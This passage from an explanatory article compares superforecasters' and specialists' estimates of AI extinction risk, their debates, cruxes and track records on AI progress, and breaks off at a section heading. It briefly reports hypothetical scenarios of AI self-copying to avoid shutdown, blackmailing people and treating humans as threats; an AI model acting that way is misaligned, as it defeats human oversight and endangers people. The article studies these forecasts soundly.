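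The superforecasters also have a selection problem. Most of them earned the title between 2011 and 2015, and the organisers concede that methods that worked then may work less well in other periods. On the tournament's first short-range questions to resolve, the superforecasters did no better overall than the specialists.

Clancy calls the tournament the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, though he knows that the groups disagreed and that it included only 14 biosecurity specialists. He thinks anyone who rejects its figures should explain why. That rule is sensible when the alternative is a quick guess. It is less helpful for choosing between the tournament's two medians, or for judging an estimate from someone who has spent years on the question and can point to particular arguments that participants missed.

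Participants finished revising their forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, the Institute called a few of them back in May 2023 to ask whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't. A few people's answers can't replace a new survey, so anyone quoting the 0.4% should say it dates from 2022.

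## Why did debate not bring the two groups together?

In April and May 2023, the organisers of the 2022 tournament ran a follow-up project on AI to see whether closer discussion would bring superforecasters and specialists together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, describes the project, and a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), followed. Two groups of eleven people argued for eight weeks and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100.

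### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. All had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected their estimates to be above 10%. Most of this group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Several also had strong forecasting records.

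The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is close to the tournament's definition of extinction, so the person with the 20% estimate can compare it with the two groups' medians. But the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians don't show what superforecasters or specialists think in general.

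The sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays on AI, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

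| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, which was news from outside the project. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Only one mentioned something that sounds like an argument from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

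Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI specialists' median forecast had also fallen during the 2022 tournament, from 6% in their private first forecasts to 3% at the end. He put little weight on the drop because news may have caused it as easily as persuasion.

### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues measure a crux by how much a person expects to learn from its answer. Their example is Alice, who also puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

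0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

If they averaged 24%, she would already have reason to say 24%. Her possible changes must therefore average out to zero, but their average size, ignoring direction, is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

The researchers use logarithms instead of percentage points, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than a move from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is

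*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

and the value of the question is the uncertainty that Alice expects it to remove. With logarithms to base 10, this is

*H*(20%) − [0.35 × *H*(28%) + 0.65 × *H*(15.7%)] ≈ 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045.

Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173 of her uncertainty. The answer about self-copying AI is worth about 2% of that, which would make the question one of the concerned group's better ones.

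Sceptics can expect to learn even less in absolute terms. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The researchers test whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people together by comparing the pair's current disagreement with their expected disagreement afterwards. They give the example of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both aliases). The question is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

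| | Chance of "yes" | Estimate now | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap (percentage points) | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives a joint probability of about 22% for "yes". The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, about 1 point less than today. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

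Even this small convergence depends on whose probability is used. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own estimate to fall on average. The expected gap shrinks only if Blake is partly right that a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks.

### The strongest cruxes

The question about METR was the best the project found for bringing people together. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce disagreement more than for any other question. This would happen mainly if the answer is no, because years of progress without these abilities would reassure the concerned group, lowering their median from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' median from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave that answer only a 1% chance.

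The table shows this question and four others that ranked high for at least one group. At the time, the two groups' median probabilities of catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Concerned group's chance of it | Sceptics' estimate if it happens | Concerned group's estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
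| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

The concerned group's median would stay at 25% after a "yes" from METR because its members disagreed about what that result would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be relieved that the tests had caught it.

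Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would be much less worried too, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. If people the participants trusted changed their minds by 2030, new evidence would probably be the reason, so Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably weren't planning to follow the crowd. But if neither group trusts the other's judgement, one group changing its mind won't do much to persuade the other.

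Many popular topics were not cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate on learning whether American economic growth averages 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the government requires tests of AI systems before release. The groups did disagree about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, with a median probability of 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group. But ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect.

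So the best single question would close about 5% of the gap by 2030. That figure could be too low, because participants considered one question at a time, and several surprises together might move them much further. It also relies on people's predictions of how they would react, which seem unreliable. The concerned group mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet during the project some of them changed their estimates a lot because of policy news. The organisers also asked twice about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, which is below their original estimate.

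### What they agreed on

Both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, where "powerful" meant better than humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median forecast was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group, so the sceptics weren't dismissing AI as hype.

The groups also gave similar answers when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These were AI causing human extinction, halving the human population, or making people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

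| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

Rodriguez took these figures to mean that the sceptics mainly expect things to go wrong later, which is partly right. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. But the question combined extinction with lesser harms, so the answers don't show that sceptics expect extinction at a later date. The median sceptic put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, while the median concerned participant put it at 12%, 600 times as high. The groups were still far apart on AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then,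 at 1% and 32%.

The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one lesser harm. They gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that made human life miserable by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. Karger says the concerned group expected either extinction or a very good future, while the sceptics expected something in between. Many sceptics thought their own numbers were alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If that view is common, the two groups may disagree much less about what governments should do than about the probabilities.

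### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than they are.

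One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the groups were doing opposite calculations. The sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities. With five steps at 30% each, the chance of extinction is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The concerned group listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 95% each, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction. Both calculations look cautious because neither treats any step as certain, but their results differ almost as much as the two groups' forecasts did. Someone who has done only one of these calculations should try the other before trusting the result.

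The sceptics also thought the world usually changes slowly. They pointed to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult tasks have taken far longer than expected, and argued that AI could not threaten everyone until it had capable robots and companies willing to adopt it. The concerned group replied that an AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it, and that human-level systems would speed up further research. They preferred to compare AI to the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents.

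The two groups also disagreed about an AI's goals. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. The concerned group answered that the AI wouldn't need to hate people, and that it might want the resources they live on or see them as a threat to its plans.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because of the position they were defending. Nobody has ever built an AI more intelligent than humans, or any technology that could kill everyone, so sceptics can point to history, while the concerned group has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader agreed but said this didn't help the concerned group, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

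This is a good reason to distrust any single story about how AI might kill everyone, but a weaker reason for settling on 0.1%. A burden of proof determines who has to make the argument, not what probability to give if the argument is only half convincing. "It has never happened" is also true of every new technology before someone builds it, and the sceptics themselves were 90% sure that powerful AI was coming.

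### Ignorance, motives and selection

The project gives fairly good evidence that the deadlock wasn't caused by one side failing to understand the other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other group had written. The sceptics also put in more work than the concerned group. But a reader of the summary spotted an important omission. The sceptics' list left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments but missed the assumption behind them.

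People can also summarize an argument without having the technical knowledge to judge it. Blake admitted that a question about the price of computing power was completely outside his or her expertise. But a lack of technical knowledge would more naturally have led the sceptics to doubt that powerful AI was coming, and they didn't doubt that.

Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. The reader who distrusted complicated arguments pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This difference in incentives is real, though superforecasters may care about their reputation for not being carried away. A simple explanation based on motives also doesn't account for more than half of the concerned group lowering their estimates within two months.

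Selection explains part of the gap, since worried people are more likely to go into AI safety. Forecasters who become very worried may also leave forecasting to work on AI, making those who stay less worried on average. Selection can explain why the groups started so far apart, but not why eight weeks of argument changed so little, unless the people selected were also unusually stubborn.

The remaining explanation is that the two groups start from different assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues favour this explanation, along with different expectations about the long-term future. It fits the evidence best, but partly because it covers whatever the other explanations can't account for. Karger concedes that it is much harder to test with data. He would like to try asking how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people who fear AI also think the Cold War was a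 narrow escape, they probably see the world as fragile in general. Another reader proposed checking whether the concerned group trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, that would look more like special pleading than a consistent way of thinking.

### Whom do Karger and Tetlock trust?

Karger declined to choose when Rodriguez asked him which group deserves more weight. He saw a case for the superforecasters, because they have a record of accuracy, and a case for the specialists, because AI may be changing too fast for anyone else to follow. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. The 2022 tournament may have missed the most extreme opinions on both sides. Three superforecasters had refused to join because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time, and some of the most worried specialists may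 have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster.

Karger's practical advice was to try both numbers. If a decision is the same at 0.3% and 3%, there is no need to choose between the groups, and if it changes, the person should be less confident in it. Rodriguez objected that people sometimes have to pick a number, and mentioned Clancy's study of the returns to science, whose results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger answered that this dependence was the most useful thing to learn. That is reasonable for a researcher, who can publish both results, but the person with the 20% estimate has to decide whether to leave her job. Karger's test will help her if she would work on AI safety even at 0.4%. Otherwise it only confirms that her decision depends on which estimate she uses.

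Tetlock doesn't pick a side in the 2024 report either. He and his co-authors write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. They expect to know by 2030 which group was better at short-range forecasts about AI, but leave open whether that group should be trusted on its forecasts for 2100.

The reader who distrusted complicated arguments would object that this is too even-handed. He thinks an argument's failure to move intelligent people with good forecasting records is very strong evidence against it, and he said he would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all gone up to 1% or 2%. This is probably the best argument for giving the sceptics more weight, but the recruitment process weakens it. The organisers invited people who were still below 1% after the 2022 tournament, where participants had already spent months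 debating these risks, so any superforecaster whom those arguments had persuaded was ineligible. The sceptics' refusal to move shows that the case for worry doesn't convince every careful person who hears it, but it is much weaker evidence of how many superforecasters the case would convince.

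## Who has been right about AI progress since then?

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions about how soon AI would pass certain tests have resolved, although its forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Most newer forecasts have also been too slow, although by 2026 the superforecasters were no longer always the group that expected slower progress.

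### The tournament questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. The biggest surprises came from four questions about AI. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), which are standard problem sets for comparing AI systems. The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

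| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The specialists did better on all four, but they too thought each result was less likely than not.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate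 on AI but less accurate on climate. Their success on AI may partly come from a general optimism about technology, though two climate questions are too few to show this.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

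However, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

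### How much the four AI results should count

One way to weigh the AI results is to multiply the ratios in the last column of the table:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

On this calculation, the evidence favours the specialists' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that either group understood AI progress better would now be 98.5% sure it was the specialists.

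But the calculation treats the four results as independent, and they weren't. Language models produced all of them, and a model that is good at competition problems is likely to do well at the Olympiad too. The forecasters can't have thought the results were independent either. Under independence, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. Most superforecasters would surely have rejected so low a figure, since they would have expected an AI that did surprisingly well on one test to do well on the others.

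If all four misses had a single cause, such as language models improving faster than expected, they count as roughly one piece of evidence. A reasonable estimate of its strength is the geometric mean of the four ratios, 65^(1/4) ≈ 2.8, or nearly 3 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would then be about 74% sure that the specialists understood AI progress better. The right ratio is probably between 3 and 65, and closer to 3 because the tests have so much in common.

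### Accuracy and worry

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, compared the groups' estimates of extreme risk for 2100, and found no pattern. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This comparison therefore gives no reason to lean towards or away from the superforecasters' 0.4%, as it would have if the most accurate participants had given the lowest or highest estimates.

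This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the tournament's scores to choose between 0.4% and 3%. Accuracy and good judgement about extreme risk could still be related, because scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, which can hide a relationship. Suppose luck accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores. A true correlation of 0.2 would then show up as 0.2 × √0.3 ≈ 0.11, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with fewer than 170 participants. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. People who were right about AI may have had different views on extinction from those who were right about hydrogen.

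More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A "yes" would therefore favour the specialists by 9 to 1, much more strongly than a "no" would favour the superforecasters (about 1.09 to 1).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

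In June 2025 the Institute began asking a new panel for monthly forecasts about AI. The panel has 339 specialists, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public answer the same questions. For many questions, participants give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They think there is a one-in-four chance that the true value will fall below the low estimate, and the same chance that it will fall above the high one. The specialists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

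Superforecasters and specialists mostly gave similar answers. Where they differed, specialists usually expected more progress. For instance, they predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while superforecasters predicted 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the specialists' 25%.

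Several forecasts about AI's abilities and the money it earns can already be checked:

| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% (specialists; superforecasters similar) | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (specialists; superforecasters similar) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, 2026 | 14% (specialists) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
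| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (specialists), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. The 2025 result, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, was just under the specialists' median high estimate of 41.3%, the top of the range they had thought likely. The following year's progress was far outside that range. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports the 94% score in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That score was above even the specialists' median high estimate of 93% for 2030.

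The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, is less dramatic than it looks. The specialists had expected AI to reach 33% only by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so the new model solved just two that no earlier model had.

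An AI's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. Less than three weeks later, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what both groups had forecast for the end of the year.

Although forecasters underestimated the speed of some AI developments, Todd writes that most of them expected AI to have had no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right about that.

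Straight-line extrapolation has also worked well for predicting AI's forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate the gap would close in about 15 months, and the Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. By July 2026 the Institute's analysis suggested that they already had, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September an AI won a seasonal tournament on Metaculus for the first time, although humans took third and fourth place.

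### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The specialists' medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the superforecasters' answers as largely similar. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a superforecaster figure of 10% for the earliest date, but wrongly gives that date as the end of 2026 instead of 2027. For 2030, the Institute published exact medians of 20.5% for superforecasters and 20.4% for specialists.

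On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the problems. He wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted it. OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations, in September.

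The panel's question hasn't formally resolved, and for 2027 it may well resolve as "no". A "yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in December that it had not decided whether Alpöge could have the prize, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. The prize rules require that a solution be published, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it, so an award before late 2028 is very unlikely. The companies may also not press for one. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that OpenAI won't claim the prize for its result.

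If people solve a problem with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. If it is correct, some of the panel may doubt that the AI was necessary.

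These rules make the 10% hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of the two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because Google DeepMind's chief executive had said the company was close to solving one of the problems. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", his 2% will get a Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the proof but forgot about the rules and said 90% would score 0.81, which is far worse.

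The forecasts for 2040 are more revealing because they left plenty of time for publication and checking. About fifteen months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the median specialist thought there was a 40% chance that AI would not have made a recognised contribution by 2040.

People closer to the subject often did no better. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers found that the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

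### Superforecasters in spring 2026

In April and May 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for specialists. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that happened, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the specialists' was 2050. To qualify, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

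Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than the specialists had. The panel had twice rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the specialists' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters still expected a slightly smaller effect, but the gap had shrunk by about half.

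The views about AI progress that some superforecasters held in 2022 are not a reliable guide to what superforecasters in general think now. Frequent updating was one of the habits that made them accurate, and they seem to have kept it up on AI, although their forecasts for METR's benchmark still look too low.

### People who expected fast progress

Some of the best-known forecasts of rapid progress came from people who had worked out in detail how they expected AI to develop. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research in 2027. Its authors have since graded it and estimate that AI has progressed about 70% to 90% as fast as they described, depending on which measures they include. At that speed, developments the scenario placed one year after its start would take 13 to 17 months. They also imagined China's government consolidating the country's AI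 projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has.

Even this scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought single most likely, and that their median dates were later. Forecasters whose median dates are later than their scenario's should expect reality to run somewhat behind it.

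Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Of the informal predictions in that article, he now counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow. Of the five forecasts he made as a member of the Institute's panel, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is the only one he thinks may have been too high.

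He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the speedup didn't last. He also misjudged small gains on benchmarks by counting the percentage points added. When an AI went from 2% to 4%, he expected the same gain to take it from 10% to 12%, but its score had doubled, and if it kept doubling at that pace, it would go from 10% to 20%.

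A larger test, which the newsletter AI Digest ran, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
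|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These worried forecasters were closer on FrontierMath than the Institute's panel, although they answered earlier. This may be partly because they had a different starting point. AI Digest's page listed a score of 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, while the Institute told its panel that the best score Epoch AI had measured was 19%. The worried forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold.

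Much of the successful forecasting consisted of extending recent trends, which requires no theory of why AI improves, so it doesn't show that detailed arguments about AI have beaten outside views. Todd attributes his own errors partly to not trusting the latest trend enough. Having a short timeline also didn't make people more accurate about 2025. In AI Digest's survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

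### Choosing winners afterwards

Anyone looking back from late 2026 can easily find people who were right about AI, but some of them were probably just lucky. Suppose 40 commentators each make a different prediction with a 5% chance of coming true. If the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Anyone whose prediction comes true will seem to have unusual insight, and few people will remember the commentators who were wrong.

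The problem is worse because forecasts about AI are far from independent. In a period of rapid progress, nearly everyone who habitually expects more than their colleagues will look accurate on benchmark after benchmark, whatever their reasons. If progress had stalled in 2025, the most cautious forecasters would have looked best on the same questions. A long list of correct predictions from a period of rapid progress may contain little more information than one correct guess about the overall pace.

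The ranking of groups also depends on which forecasts a reader picks. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. That is true of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but on the Institute's panel, superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the specialists' for FrontierMath and slightly higher for METR's benchmark. Todd also says that leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. But that rule was chosen after the results were in. It would be fairer to choose the people and questions in advance and count every answer, as the Institute's panel does.

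### From progress to danger

The superforecasters' misses on AI progress are a reason to raise their 0.4%, but probably not by much. Their estimate depends on how likely they thought very powerful AI was by 2100 and how likely such AI was to kill everyone. The resolved questions are mainly evidence about the first probability. If the superforecasters were wrong only about when AI would arrive, a corrected estimate might be about the 1% they gave when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, still a twentieth of the 20% estimate. The sceptics in the follow-up project already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so raising that chance to account for faster progress could hardly increase their 0.1%.

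The superforecasters' misses on AI progress matter more for their risk estimates at earlier dates. In 2022 they placed more than 90% of the century's risk after 2050. If AI reaches a given level decades sooner than they expected, some of that risk comes earlier. Faster progress may also increase the total risk by giving researchers and governments less time to prepare. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety now should be especially reluctant to rely on the 2022 figures for 2030 and 2050.

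The sceptics' argument that the world usually changes slowly has been a poor guide to AI progress in mathematics and programming, so it deserves less trust as a reason to dismiss the risk of disaster. It is stronger for anything that depends on robots or factories. The sceptics' other arguments, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, don't depend on how fast AI improves, and no benchmark result has tested them.

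No one who predicted fast progress has shown that they can also judge the danger. The closest thing to a test in AI Digest's survey was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. So even a group of mostly worried people underestimated how soon a model would give useful help to someone trying to make such a weapon. But the rating covers only what a model could help people do, not how often anyone will try or whether an AI would ever turn against humanity.

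The person with the 20% estimate can do the same calculation on her own number. Suppose she reached it by giving powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 22% chance of causing extinction if it does. Even if events since 2022 made her certain that it will arrive, her total would rise only from 20% to 22%. If she predicted every benchmark correctly, that is some reason to trust her 90%, but the 22% still depends on her arguments about what such an AI would do.

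## Do all forecasters with good records give low estimates of extreme risk?

Forecasters with good records disagree about extreme risk from AI, so someone who decides to trust them still has to choose which ones. The superforecasters' 0.4% estimate came from fewer than ninety people in a single tournament in 2022. Other people with good forecasting records answered similar questions about AI at almost the same time, and some gave much higher estimates. AI systems have since matched superforecasters on short-range questions, and these systems also give higher estimates of AI risk.

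### Samotsvety's estimates

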